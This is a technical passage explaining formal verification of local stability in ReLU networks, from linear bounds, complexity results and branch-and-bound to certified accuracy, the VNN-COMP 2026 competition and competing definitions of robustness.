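which places r between 0.5v and 0.5v + 0.5. The upper line is the same as DeepPoly's, and so is the lower bound of 2 on w. The lower line is different and improves the upper bound on w from 5 to 4. On the other hand, it allows r to be as low as −0.5.

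| Method | Range of w | Range of r | Lower bound on w − r | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −7 to 6 | 0 to 4 | −11 | false alarm |
| Symbolic | 0 to 5 | 0 to 1 | −1 | false alarm |
| Zonotope with parallel lines | 2 to 4 | −0.5 to 1 | 2 | proof |
| DeepPoly | 2 to 5 | 0 to 1 | 2 | proof |
| True values | 2 to 3.5 | 0 to 1 | 2 | stable |

The parallel lines and DeepPoly's lines enclose the same area here because v ranges equally far on both sides of zero. When the range is lopsided, DeepPoly's lines enclose less area, but neither method gives tighter bounds on every network.

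### Several ReLUs at once

All these methods approximate one ReLU at a time, so even the best linear bounds for each one can miss a constraint that links the inputs of several ReLUs. Urban shows this with an example from the 2019 work on k-ReLU, a method that approximates k ReLUs jointly.

Suppose two neurons have inputs y and z that lie in the diamond |y| + |z| ≤ 2. Each input on its own can range from −2 to 2, so the separate upper lines are 0.5y + 1 and 0.5z + 1. Adding them gives

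ReLU(y) + ReLU(z) ≤ 0.5(y + z) + 2.

Treating the two ReLUs together, k-ReLU obtains a stronger constraint, which we can rearrange as

ReLU(y) + ReLU(z) ≤ 0.5(y + z) + 1.

The stronger constraint follows from the identity |y| = 2·ReLU(y) − y. Applying it to both neurons turns the diamond's condition, |y| + |z| ≤ 2, into a linear condition on the inputs and outputs of the ReLUs. The separate lines use only |y| ≤ 2 and |z| ≤ 2, which allow |y| + |z| to reach 4.

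This diamond occurs in Singh and colleagues' network, where the ReLU inputs are x0 + x1 and x0 − x1, with x0 and x1 between −1 and 1. The joint constraint then gives e = c + d ≤ x0 + 1, so e is at most 2, compared with DeepPoly's bound of 3. This lowers the upper bound on the difference between the scores from 4 to 3, which is the difference's true maximum.

Treating neurons jointly would not help in the extended lecture network, since v is the only neuron whose ReLU can be either on or off within P(x). Larger networks can have many such neurons, and the analyst must choose which of them to group and how large to make k. A larger k gives tighter bounds but requires more computation. PRIMA, a later method that Urban also lists, reduces the computation by approximating the smallest convex shape around each group instead of computing it exactly.

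## How hard stability is to decide and what has been proved for trained networks

Bounding several ReLUs jointly gives tighter bounds than bounding them one at a time, but it can still fail to prove that a stable network is stable. A verifier that treats every ReLU exactly can avoid false alarms, but its running time can double with each neuron that might be either on or off within P(x).

### Checking a claim of instability

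A ReLU network that predicts class c at x is unstable on an L∞ ball around x if it predicts another class for some input in the ball. Wurm's evidence for instability consists of the on/off state of each ReLU at such an input and a class j that scores higher than c there. This takes one bit per ReLU and one class label, whereas writing down the input exactly might take a great many digits.

Once the state of every ReLU is fixed, all the conditions on the bad input x′ are linear:

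- For each coordinate, x_i − ε ≤ x′_i ≤ x_i + ε.
- If a ReLU is on, its input sum is at least 0 and its output equals that sum.
- If a ReLU is off, its input sum is at most 0 and its output is 0.
- The score of j is greater than the score of c.

Finding numbers that satisfy a system like this is a linear programming problem, which algorithms can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size. Any solution is a counterexample to stability. If there is no solution, this combination of states yields no counterexample, but another might.

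Deciding whether a ReLU network with rational weights is *unstable* on an L∞ ball is in NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers all have short evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. A single combination of ReLU states can serve as this evidence. Deciding whether the network is stable is in co-NP, the class of problems whose "no" answers all have such evidence, and a proof of stability has to rule out every combination.

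The two-neuron network used earlier is small enough to list every combination. Its hidden neurons are h₁ = max(0, z) and h₂ = max(0, −z), where z runs from −1 to 1. The score for class B is h₁ + h₂, and the score for class A is a constant k.

| h₁ | h₂ | Inputs that fit | Largest score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| off | on | −1 to 0 | 1 |
| on | on | only 0 | 0 |
| off | off | only 0 | 0 |

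The first row alone proves that the network is unstable for k = 0.5, and all four rows together prove that it is stable for k = 1.5.

### Why a fast general method is unlikely

In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) describe verification of ReLU networks as NP-complete, a result they credit to Katz and colleagues, who introduced the solver Reluplex in 2017. A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and every other problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. No one has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

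Wurm proves that deciding fixed-class stability is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks and the L∞ distance. Restricting the inputs to a ball around a single input therefore doesn't make the problem easier than verification in this general sense, which allows any linear conditions on the inputs and outputs. The proof uses a chain of reductions that ends with a ball of infinite radius, but a network from the middle of the chain also gives a direct argument for a ball of finite radius.

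The argument starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A formula consists of n clauses such as "a or not b or d", and the question is whether some choice of true and false makes every clause hold. Wurm's network has one input v for each variable, which it clips to the range from 0 to 1. For the variable a it then computes

a⁺ = 2·max(0, v − ½) and a⁻ = 2·max(0, ½ − v).

At most one of a⁺ and a⁻ is positive. The network uses a⁺ wherever the formula contains "a" and a⁻ wherever it contains "not a". For each clause, it adds the three values and caps the sum at 1. It then adds the results for all clauses to get a total S.

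If some truth assignment satisfies the formula, setting the inputs to 1 for true and 0 for false gives S = n. If no assignment does, at least one clause contributes 0 at every input, so S never exceeds n − 1. Let class B's score be S and class A's score be n − ½, and take the L∞ ball of radius ½ around the point where every input is ½. At that point S is 0, so the network predicts A. The network is stable on the ball exactly when no assignment satisfies the formula, so a fast test for stability would also be a fast test for 3-SAT.

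This result is about the worst case, and a trained network doesn't have to resemble a logic puzzle. In the seven-line network from the first section, no ReLU changes state within 0.01 of (1, 0), so one linear program is enough to decide stability there.

### The effect of the activation function and the distance

Without nonlinear activations the problem becomes easy. Wurm proves that it is then solvable in polynomial time for the L1 and L∞ distances, using one linear program for each rival class. For L∞ there is even a formula. The whole network reduces to a single weighted sum, so the difference between two scores has the form w·x′ + b, and its minimum on the ball is

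(w·x + b) − ε·Σ_i |w_i|.

The NP argument for ReLU networks also covers the L1 distance, because the distance limit can be written as linear conditions. These use a variable d_i for each coordinate, with −d_i ≤ x′_i − x_i ≤ d_i, and limit the sum of the d_i to ε.

The L2 ball requires Σ_i (x′_i − x_i)² ≤ ε², which is not linear, so Wurm's linear programming argument no longer applies. Wurm suggests that distances other than L1 and L∞ may move the problem from NP towards ∃ℝ, a presumably much harder class whose typical problem is deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. The problem is at least as hard under the other p-norm distances, because Wurm also translates stability under L1 or L∞ into stability under them. The 3-SAT network, for example, clips its inputs, so any L2 ball that contains the whole unit cube gives the same answer as the cube.

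For L2 in particular, an argument that Wurm doesn't consider seems to avoid the need for ∃ℝ. With the ReLU states fixed, one can minimise the squared distance from x subject to the linear conditions and compare the minimum with ε². This is a convex quadratic program, which can also be solved in polynomial time. Ties need some care, but short evidence of instability would then exist for L2 as well.

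### How the number of cases grows

The simplest exact method tries every combination of ReLU states. Bounds on each neuron's input reduce the number of combinations, because a neuron whose input range doesn't cross zero has only one possible state. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) calls such neurons stable and the others unstable. "Decided" and "undecided" are less confusing here, because a network can have many undecided neurons and still be stable at x.

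With k undecided ReLUs there are up to 2^k linear programs. A computer that solves a thousand per second would need:

| Undecided ReLUs | Linear programs | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | about 1 million | 17 minutes |
| 30 | about 1 billion | 12 days |
| 50 | about 10^15 | 36,000 years |

Many combinations may be impossible, especially when there are few inputs. In a network with two inputs, each neuron in the first hidden layer switches along a straight line, and 50 lines divide the plane into at most 1,276 regions. At most 1,276 of the 2^50 (about 10^15) combinations can therefore occur, except at points on the lines themselves. With 784 inputs, 50 neurons can produce all 2^50 combinations.

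### Branch and bound

Most complete verifiers combine case splitting with the kind of bounds that the previous section worked through. Elsaleh and colleagues describe the usual procedure, known as branch and bound:

1. Compute bounds for the whole ball. If they show that class c always wins, the network is stable.
2. Otherwise choose an undecided ReLU and create two subproblems, one with the neuron on and one with it off.
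3. Recompute the bounds in each subproblem. Discard the subproblem if c always wins there, or if no input meets its conditions.
4. Split the remaining subproblems in the same way. Stop if an actual input with another class turns up, which proves instability, or if no subproblems remain, which proves stability.

In the two-neuron network with k = 1.5, splitting on h₁ is the same as dividing the interval at z = 0, which removed the false alarm earlier. This split decides both neurons, so the verifier doesn't have to check the remaining combinations. In a larger network, discarding a subproblem with 30 undecided ReLUs can avoid solving up to a billion linear programs.

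The procedure is complete because a subproblem in which every ReLU has a fixed state is a linear program, which a solver can solve exactly. But completeness assumes unlimited time, and a tool that reaches its time limit returns "unknown", as an incomplete method can.

Some verifiers pass the case splitting to a general solver for mixed-integer programs, which are linear programs where some variables must be whole numbers. Let v be a ReLU's input, with a range from L (negative) to H (positive), let h be its output, and let a be 0 or 1. The ReLU is then equivalent to

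h ≥ 0, h ≥ v, h ≤ H·a, h ≤ v − L·(1 − a).

These constraints force h = v when a = 1 and h = 0 when a = 0. Solvers usually begin by letting a take any value between 0 and 1. Eliminating a then gives h ≤ H·(v − L)/(H − L), which is DeepPoly's upper line. The exact method therefore starts from the same approximation and removes it one neuron at a time.

A verifier can also reuse the cases it has ruled out. If no input in the ball has neuron 3 on and neuron 8 off, the verifier of Elsaleh and colleagues records that pair as a conflict, and a logic solver excludes every later subproblem that contains it. The conflict remains valid for any smaller ball around x, because every input in the smaller ball is also in the original one, but it may not hold for a larger ball.

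*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how current tools combine these techniques. The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses linear bounds similar to DeepPoly's but tunes them by gradient ascent instead of setting them by a fixed rule. It then uses the conditions from each split when computing the bounds, and also uses mixed-integer programming for smaller networks. PyRAT, which came third, divides the input region for small problems and splits on ReLUs for larger ReLU networks.

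### What intervals can prove in principle

Interval analysis takes the least computation of these methods and gives the loosest bounds, but it can still be nearly exact on some networks. Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019) proved in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* that, for any continuous function f on a closed and bounded region and any tolerance δ > 0, there is a ReLU network that stays within δ of f and for which interval analysis is nearly exact. If the true range of f on a box is from l to u, the analysis returns an interval that lies between l − δ and u + δ.

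The theorem applies directly to classification. Suppose f is above 1 on the balls around inputs of one class and below −1 on the balls around inputs of the other. Then, by the theorem with δ = 0.5, there is a network with an interval proof of stability on all these balls.

Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, later proved what looks like the opposite. They take the points −2, 0 and 2 on a line, with 0 in one class and −2 and 2 in the other. Balls around these points don't overlap at any radius below 1, but no ReLU network of any size or shape has interval proofs for all three points at every radius below 1.

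Both theorems can be true because they put the network and the radius in a different order. Baader and colleagues fix the task, including the radius, and then find a network to suit it. Mirman and colleagues fix the network and then find a radius at which the proof fails. A small family of networks, which comes from neither paper, shows the two results side by side. For a number t between 0 and 1, let

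g(z) = 1 − (max(0, z − t) + max(0, −z − t))/(1 − t),

and let the sign of g determine the class. Whatever the value of t, g is positive between −1 and 1 and negative outside, so the true stability radius is 1 at each of the three points. Because interval analysis treats the two ReLUs as independent, it proves stability at z = 0 only for radii below (1 + t)/2.

| t | Weight 1/(1 − t) | Interval proofs at 0 reach | True radius |
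|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.995 | 1 |

For any radius below 1, some network in the family has a proof, but no single network has proofs for all of them.

The general proof by Mirman and colleagues follows the same pattern. A network that is stable at all three points for every radius below 1 must output 0 at −1 and at 1, because its output is continuous and changes sign there. The proof shows that whenever a ReLU network takes the same value at two such points, the output range computed by the analysis includes that value for some interval strictly between them. The analysis therefore can't exclude an output of 0 on some ball of radius less than 1 around the middle point, although the true output there is always positive.

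Their second theorem limits networks with one hidden layer much more severely. It applies to points spaced 2 apart with alternating classes, and to networks that output exactly 1 or −1 at those points. For a radius α of at most 1, no such network has interval proofs for ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more points. At α = 0.1, a tenth of the largest possible radius, 25 points are too many. A network with one hidden layer can be stable at all these points, so the limit comes from the interval proof method. Depth helps, and Mirman and colleagues cite a result that networks with two hidden layers can approximate functions in a form that intervals can analyse.

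They suggest that their theorems help explain why provable networks are so much less accurate than ordinary ones. The three-point theorem is weak evidence for this, because it only excludes proofs at radii arbitrarily close to half the gap between classes. At any smaller fixed radius, the theorem of Baader and colleagues guarantees that a suitable network exists, though training may not find it.

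### Certified accuracy

Researchers summarise proofs over a test set as *certified accuracy*. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) defines it as the share of a validation set for which a verifier proves robustness within the ball of radius ε. The fixed class is usually the true label. The same paper reports accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. This accuracy can't be lower than certified accuracy.

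The true value lies between the two figures. Suppose a network classifies 90 of 100 images correctly, attacks change the prediction on 20 of those 90, and a verifier proves stability for 55. The network is correct and stable on at least 55 images and at most 70. The 15 images in between are undetermined, though a stronger attack could show that some are unstable or a more precise verifier could prove that some are stable.

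Certified accuracy depends heavily on training. According to Mirman and colleagues, when a network is trained in the ordinary way, verifiers can prove stability for only a small percentage of the inputs that resist attack. Das and colleagues attribute this to undecided ReLUs, each of which adds an approximation error that later layers compound. Certified training therefore computes bounds during training and adjusts the weights to raise the guaranteed margin. Its simplest form computes interval bounds over the whole ball. SABR, a later method, uses smaller boxes inside the ball, which gives tighter bounds and tends to preserve more ordinary accuracy.

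A certified accuracy is hard to interpret without the radius ε at which it was proved. Mirman and colleagues gave 60.5% as the best certified accuracy for CIFAR-10 in 2021, compared with more than 95% for ordinary accuracy, but did not state ε. Recent papers usually report CIFAR-10 results at radii of 2/255 and 8/255, and a proof at 8/255 has to cover a ball four times as wide in each of 3,072 dimensions.

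*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) calls Lipschitz-based methods the unquestioned state of the art at 8/255, and leaves that radius out of its own comparison of training methods for ReLU networks. A Lipschitz bound is a number K such that the margin changes by at most K times the distance an input moves. If the margin at x is m, the network is stable at every distance below m/K. For example, the margin formula for the seven-line network near (1, 0) gives K = 2.744 for the L∞ distance. For most networks a valid K is far too large to be useful, so Lipschitz-based methods use layers designed to keep K small and known in advance.

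### From a test set to a new input

A certified accuracy of 60% means that, for 60% of the test images, the network's prediction is correct and the verifier has proved it stable. This proves nothing about any particular new image, but it estimates the share of new images from the same source that the network would classify correctly and the verifier could prove stable. The 95% confidence interval for that share is about 50% to 69% with 100 test images and 59% to 61% with 10,000.

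The estimate no longer applies if the source of the inputs changes or if an attacker can choose the starting image. An attacker who knows that 40% of images lack a proof can concentrate on those. A guarantee for a new input requires running the verifier on that input, and the guarantee is then of own-class stability.

### Variation between training runs

A certified accuracy also applies only to one trained network, and retraining with a different random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training, can change it greatly. Le and Cao trained ten small residual networks on MNIST that differed only in their seed, and ten more to detect frost in images of the surface of Mars. They then ran α,β-CROWN on the first 100 test images for each network, with a limit of five minutes per image.

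| Data | ε | Mean share proved stable | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |
| Mars | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points |
| Mars | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points |

The ordinary accuracy of the MNIST networks hardly varied, with a mean of 99.47% and a standard deviation of 0.057 points, but their provable stability differed by as much as 83 points.

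Le and Cao compare this spread with the gains in 11 papers on certified robustness. The largest gain was 9.85 points, and none of the papers reported confidence intervals. They conclude that many published improvements may be no larger than the effect of the seed.

The warning is justified, but the experiment probably overstates the problem for those papers. Le and Cao used ordinary training, whereas many of the methods they survey train networks to be provably stable, and such networks may vary less. They also chose radii where the share of proofs drops steeply. Between ε = 0.006 and 0.008, the MNIST mean falls by about 30 points for every 0.001 increase in ε, so networks whose typical radii differ by only 0.001 can have very different totals. An image without a proof after five minutes also counts against the network even if the network is stable there, so part of the spread may reflect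 how easy each network is to verify.

They also split the 100 images into two halves to see whether a network that did well on one half did well on the other. The correlation was at least 0.966 at every radius for MNIST but fell as low as 0.311 for the Mars images. With 50 images per half, chance alone can shift a share near 60% by about 7 points, which is more than the Mars networks differed at that radius.

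Someone who has to deploy a single network can still train ten and keep the one with the most proofs, because each proof holds for that network regardless of its seed. But measuring the share of images with proofs on the same images used to choose the network will tend to overestimate it, so a fair estimate requires new images.

### Measured stability radii

For a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, Elsaleh and colleagues tried to determine the stability radius at 1,000 MNIST test images instead of fixing ε. Their procedure repeatedly tests a radius between the current lower and upper bounds and stops when the bounds are at most 0.001 apart.

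Within the time limit, the complete verifier Marabou determined the radius for 160 of the 1,000 images. Reusing conflicts from tests at larger radii raised this to 185 and reduced the average time per image from 316 to 234 seconds. More than four fifths of the images remained unresolved, although the network had only 512 hidden neurons.

Finding an image's stability radius takes a lot of computation because the search narrows to radii near the true one, where stability is hardest to decide. Well below the true radius, loose bounds are often enough for a proof, and well above it, counterexamples tend to be plentiful. Close to the true radius, the verifier has to prove that inputs with almost zero margin keep their class, or find one of the few inputs that change class. The images it resolves are likely to be easier than the rest, so their average radius could misrepresent the whole test set.

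### The 2026 verification competition

The annual competition VNN-COMP compares verifiers on the same problems and hardware. In 2026 it had 13 tools and 30 benchmarks, with 553 networks and 3,618 instances. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Many instances concern the stability of image classifiers, while others concern properties of aircraft collision avoidance, power grids or controllers.

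A correct proof or a valid counterexample earned 10 points, a wrong answer lost 150 points, and "unknown" scored zero. Ladner and colleagues then scaled the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool received 100. The ranking therefore shows which tools did best, but not how much of a benchmark they solved. A tool that solves 3 of 18 instances scores 100 if no other tool solves more.

α,β-CROWN, the winner every year since 2021, came first again. Second place went to vibecheck, which its developers built in two months, mostly with an AI coding assistant. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, came ninth. It searches for a counterexample with a standard attack and then tries linear bounds, first with fixed lines and then with tuned ones, but it never splits cases. Its author submitted it partly to identify benchmarks that have become too easy.

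The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. If tools disagree, the one that claims a violation has to produce a valid counterexample, so a false claim of stability is not penalised when nobody finds one. SobolBox, the entrant that came twelfth, reports that a property holds if an extensive search finds no violations, and its developer describes these results as "high-confidence but unsound".

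### The largest networks

The largest network in the competition was VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters and about 150,000 input values. Its benchmark had 18 instances with an average time limit of 20 minutes. The network's inclusion does not show that any tool completed a proof for a network of this size.

Records for incomplete methods also need careful interpretation. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) presents Scepter, which runs DeepPoly and seven other analyses on much larger networks than before. Scepter completed the DeepPoly analysis on ResNet50, with 2.94 million neurons, and on VGG-16, with 13.6 million. The largest network on which any competing DeepPoly program finished had about 968,000 neurons.

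Memory is a large part of the difficulty. A table with one coefficient for every pair of neurons in VGG-16 would have about 1.8 × 10^14 entries. Most of these are zero, and many of the others repeat, because a convolutional layer applies the same few weights all over an image. Scepter works out this pattern once from the network's architecture and reuses it for every new input. When Scepter completes an analysis, it returns sound bounds, but these may be too loose to prove stability. In a separate test, Scepter divided the input region into parts and proved 68 properties, each within 25 seconds, that a competing program could not prove in that time.

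The largest networks for which proofs have been claimed are those designed around a Lipschitz bound. Le and Cao's survey includes LipNeXt (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), whose title claims certified robustness for models with a billion parameters. Such a proof uses only the scores at x and the known value of K, so it takes about as much computation as running the network once. Network size is therefore much less of an obstacle than it is for branch and bound, but the method doesn't help with an existing network whose designers did not keep K small.

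## How stability differs from other robustness properties

Lipschitz-based proofs bound how much a network's scores can change, whereas local stability only concerns which score is highest. Researchers call both properties, and several others, "robustness". *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2021) defines four of these properties and compares their logical strength.

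### Four definitions

Let f(x) be the list of scores at x, and let y be the correct class of x. Each definition makes a demand on every input x′ within a distance ε of x:

- *Classification robustness*: y has the highest score at x′. This is fixed-class stability for the true label.
- *Strong classification robustness*: the score of y at x′ is above a threshold η.
- *Standard robustness*: ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ, so the scores change by at most δ.
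- *Lipschitz robustness*: ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ L·‖x′ − x‖, so the scores change by at most L times as much as the input.

The threshold version exists because networks are trained by following gradients. The score of y changes gradually with the weights, so it has a useful gradient. The choice of the highest score does not, since it stays the same under most tiny changes to the weights and then jumps.

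Lipschitz robustness implies standard robustness with δ = Lε, because ‖x′ − x‖ is at most ε. The converse fails for any given L, since a score can change by as much as δ over a very short distance. Some functions, such as √|z| at z = 0, have standard robustness without being Lipschitz robust for any L. Casadio and colleagues state that this is also possible for a model, but it is not possible for a ReLU network, because its slopes have a finite maximum.

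Strong classification robustness implies classification robustness if the scores are probabilities that add up to 1 and η is at least 0.5. A class with a probability above 0.5 leaves less than 0.5 for the other classes combined, so none of them can match it. Lower thresholds don't guarantee this. With η = 0.35, the probabilities 0.40, 0.45 and 0.15 would meet the threshold for the first class, although the second class has the highest probability.

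The cases below show that there are no other implications among the four properties. In each case, ε = 0.1, η = 0.52, δ = 0.1 and L = 1, and the output change is the largest change in any class's probability.

| Probability of the correct class, from x to the edge of the ball | Classification | Strong | Standard | Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls steadily from 0.51 to 0.49 (two classes) | no | no | yes | yes |
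| Rises steadily from 0.55 to 0.95 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Stays at 0.4, with two rivals at 0.3 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Rises from 0.60 to 0.65 within a distance of 0.01, then stays there | yes | yes | yes | no |

The first row shows that a small output change need not preserve the class. But if no score changes by more than δ, the class can't change when the margin m at x is above 2δ, because the winning score falls by at most δ and each rival rises by at most δ. Similarly, Lipschitz robustness preserves the class at every distance up to ε that is also below m/(2L). *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) gives a general formula, in which the 2 becomes √2 when the input and output distances are both L2.

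Casadio and colleagues use cases like the first two rows to argue against classification robustness. In their example, a network labels an image as a 7 with 51% confidence. If a small change to the image raises this to 91%, classification robustness still holds, although the confidence has risen sharply for no good reason. If the change lowers it to 49%, the label switches to 9 and classification robustness fails, although the output has barely changed. They recommend avoiding both classification properties where possible.

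That advice makes sense if people will read the probabilities. If a machine acts only on the class, the fall from 51% to 49% changes its behavior but the rise to 91% doesn't, so local stability is the more relevant property. It is also easier to interpret. Casadio and colleagues concede that classification robustness is the clearest of the four and Lipschitz robustness the least clear, because few people could say what it means for probabilities to change at most twice as much as pixels.

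### Proofs and random samples

Casadio and colleagues trained networks on two sets of greyscale images: Fashion-MNIST, which shows clothing, and a ten-class selection of German traffic signs. Each network had one hidden layer, which they reduced from 100 neurons to 30 for the proofs. They ran the proofs in Marabou on 200 test images. They set ε = 0.1, δ = 10 and L = 10, and limited the scores to between −100 and 100. The table shows the share of images for which each property held.

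| Training | Clothing: classification | Clothing: standard | Signs: classification | Signs: standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0% |
| For strong classification robustness | 2.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0% |
| For standard robustness | 2.0% | 65.8% | 3.0% | 24.0% |
| For Lipschitz robustness | 34.0% | 100% | 4.5% | 97.0% |

(65.8% isn't a whole number of images out of 200, so that test probably covered fewer.)

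None of the eight networks, including the two trained for Lipschitz robustness, satisfied it on any image. One reason is that the settings made the Lipschitz test stricter. With L = 10, it allows a change of at most 10 × 0.1 = 1 at the edge of the ball, while the standard test, with δ = 10, allows a change of up to 10. A network can therefore fail the Lipschitz test on every image even if it passes the standard test on all of them.

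The last row also shows how much the margin matters. The clothing network trained for Lipschitz robustness kept its scores within 10 of their original values on every image but provably kept the right class on only 34% of them.

Training for strong classification robustness hardly helped, although that property is meant to be the stronger of the two classification properties. This is possibly because the scores weren't probabilities. Casadio and colleagues left out softmax, the function that usually turns scores into probabilities, because Marabou could not handle it. If the training applied its threshold of 0.52 directly to scores that could be as high as 100, the right class could meet the threshold without having the highest score.

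Standard robustness held for 100% of random inputs sampled from the balls, and strong classification robustness held for more than 98%. Yet verification proved standard robustness for only 0.5% of clothing images on the ordinary network. The figures differ because sampling estimates the share of nearby inputs that meet the requirement, whereas verification counts an image only if every nearby input does. If one in a billion inputs near an image fails, sampling will almost certainly miss it, but the image cannot be verified.

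With 784 pixels, random samples also stay far from the worst case. If a score is a weighted sum of the pixels and all the weights have the same size, the worst case moves every pixel by ε in the direction that lowers the score, and the effects add up. In a random sample, about half the pixels raise the score and half lower it, so most of the effects cancel. The worst case is √(3 × 784), or about 48, standard deviations from the average. If the worst case changes the score by 40, which is four times the permitted 10, a random change will usually be below 1 and will practically never reach 10.

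These results are from 2021 and cover networks with 30 hidden neurons, so they are a poor guide to what current verifiers can prove. The explanation of why sampling misses rare failures still applies.

Later work on Lipschitz robustness has mostly built the bound into the network, so there is no need to prove it after training. Brau and colleagues explain that a network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its layers' constants. A ReLU has a constant of 1. For the L2 distance, the constant of a weighted-sum layer is the largest factor by which its weights can stretch a vector. If every layer has a constant of 1, the network's scores cannot change more than the input does, wherever the input lies.

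Even a known Lipschitz constant normally gives only a lower bound on the stability radius. The exception is a signed distance classifier, whose score equals the distance to the decision boundary, so running the network once gives the exact radius.

### Why stability can't hold at every input

A useful network can have standard and Lipschitz robustness at every possible input, but not local stability with a fixed radius, at least when the inputs form a connected domain (one that isn't split into separate pieces).

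Suppose a classifier is stable with radius ε > 0 at every input in such a domain. To begin with, let the domain also contain the straight line between any two of its inputs, as the set of all images with pixel values from 0 to 1 does. Take any two inputs a and b, and divide the line between them into equal steps no longer than ε:

a = p₀, p₁, p₂, …, p_n = b.

The classifier is stable at p₀, and p₁ is within ε of p₀, so both get the same class. It is also stable at p₁, so p₂ gets that class too. Repeating this step along the line to b shows that b has the same class as a. Since a and b could be any two inputs, the classifier is constant.

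If the domain has a more complicated shape, let R be the set of all inputs reachable from a by steps of at most ε within the domain. Any input within ε of a member of R is also in R, so if some inputs were outside R, they would all be more than ε away from it, and the domain would consist of two separate pieces. A connected domain therefore has no inputs outside R, and every input in it has the same class as a.

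Under the L∞ distance, one step of 8/255 can change every pixel by up to eight grey levels, so a chain of 32 steps can turn any image into any other. A network that was stable at this radius for every possible image would therefore give every image the same class, whether it showed a cat or a ship.

Letting the radius vary between inputs still can't make a non-constant classifier stable everywhere on a connected domain. If every input had a positive radius, however small, each class would occupy a region that includes the immediate surroundings of all its members, and a connected domain can't consist of two or more such regions. Some inputs must therefore have a stability radius of zero, such as the tied input near (0.993, 0) in the seven-line network.

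Stored 8-bit images are isolated points and don't form a connected domain, but the chain argument still works for any radius of at least 1/255, because steps of one grey level connect all the images. Below 1/255, each ball contains only the original image, so stability holds trivially.

This is consistent with proofs for a test set, which only require stability in a ball around each test image. The network can still change its prediction between those balls.

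### Definitions of global robustness

ISO/IEC's standard distinguishes local robustness properties, which concern one sample input, from global ones, which hold over all possible inputs. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) lists several definitions of global robustness and concludes that researchers have not agreed on one. Stability cannot hold at every input, so each definition has to weaken it.

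*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) adds an extra class, ⊥, which means that the network declines to give a reliable prediction. A network is globally robust for a radius ε if any two inputs within ε of each other get the same class or at least one of them gets ⊥. A series of steps no longer than ε can lead from an image classified as a cat to one classified as a ship, but it has to pass through ⊥. An attacker who can change an input by at most ε can turn an ordinary prediction into ⊥, but not into a different ordinary class.

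Any sound verifier can produce such a classifier. *Beyond Robustness* (2021) is about classifiers made of decision trees, but the construction it describes works for other types too. The new classifier gives the original prediction wherever the verifier proves the original stable, and ⊥ everywhere else. If two inputs within ε of each other both get classes other than ⊥, the original classifier is stable at both, so the classes agree.

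This construction may abstain more than necessary. Suppose the input is a single number z, with class A for negative values and class B for the rest. The original classifier is stable with radius ε only where z is at least about ε from 0, so the new classifier abstains on a band of width 2ε. The definition requires a band only half as wide, from −ε/2 to ε/2. An incomplete verifier widens the band further, because the new classifier also abstains on every false alarm.

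*Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) instead requires robustness only for inputs that the network classifies with enough confidence. For a class c, the goal is to find the lowest confidence threshold such that every input assigned to c with at least that confidence stays in c under any permitted perturbation. If the confidence is the margin between the scores, and the margin changes by at most K times the distance an input moves, any threshold above Kε is high enough, where ε is the largest distance a perturbation can move an input. The paper also defines a targeted version, which only rules out changes to one particular class and suits designers who can accept some mistakes but not others.

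Both approaches have trivial solutions. A network that always abstains is globally robust for every ε, and so is one whose confidence never reaches the threshold. Global robustness is therefore informative only together with a second measure, such as the share of realistic inputs that the network assigns to an ordinary class or classifies with confidence above the threshold.

Another definition in the survey compares two copies of the network, one given an input and the other its perturbed version, and requires every pair of outputs to differ by no more than a fixed amount. The survey calls this amount ε, although most definitions use that letter for the input distance. The chain argument doesn't force such a network to be constant, because small output changes can accumulate. Over 32 steps, a probability can rise from 0 to 1 if the allowed change per step is at least 1/32, or about 0.03.

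### Networks that output numbers

Many networks estimate a quantity instead of choosing a class. Their outputs nearly always change a little when the input does, so a stability requirement needs a tolerance.

ISO/IEC defines stability as the extent to which a network's output "remains the same when its inputs are changed", which covers both networks with numerical outputs and classifiers. Verifying a stability property can mean checking whether the variation stays under a threshold or finding the largest stable domain. The threshold check is standard robustness for a network with numerical outputs, and local stability at a given ε for a classifier. For a classifier, finding the largest stable domain means finding the stability radius. The standard recommends stability properties for domains where the expected behaviour is regular. It also defines an opposite property, sensitivity, as the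 extent to which the output varies, and notes that the output should change in response to informative changes in the input but not to noise.

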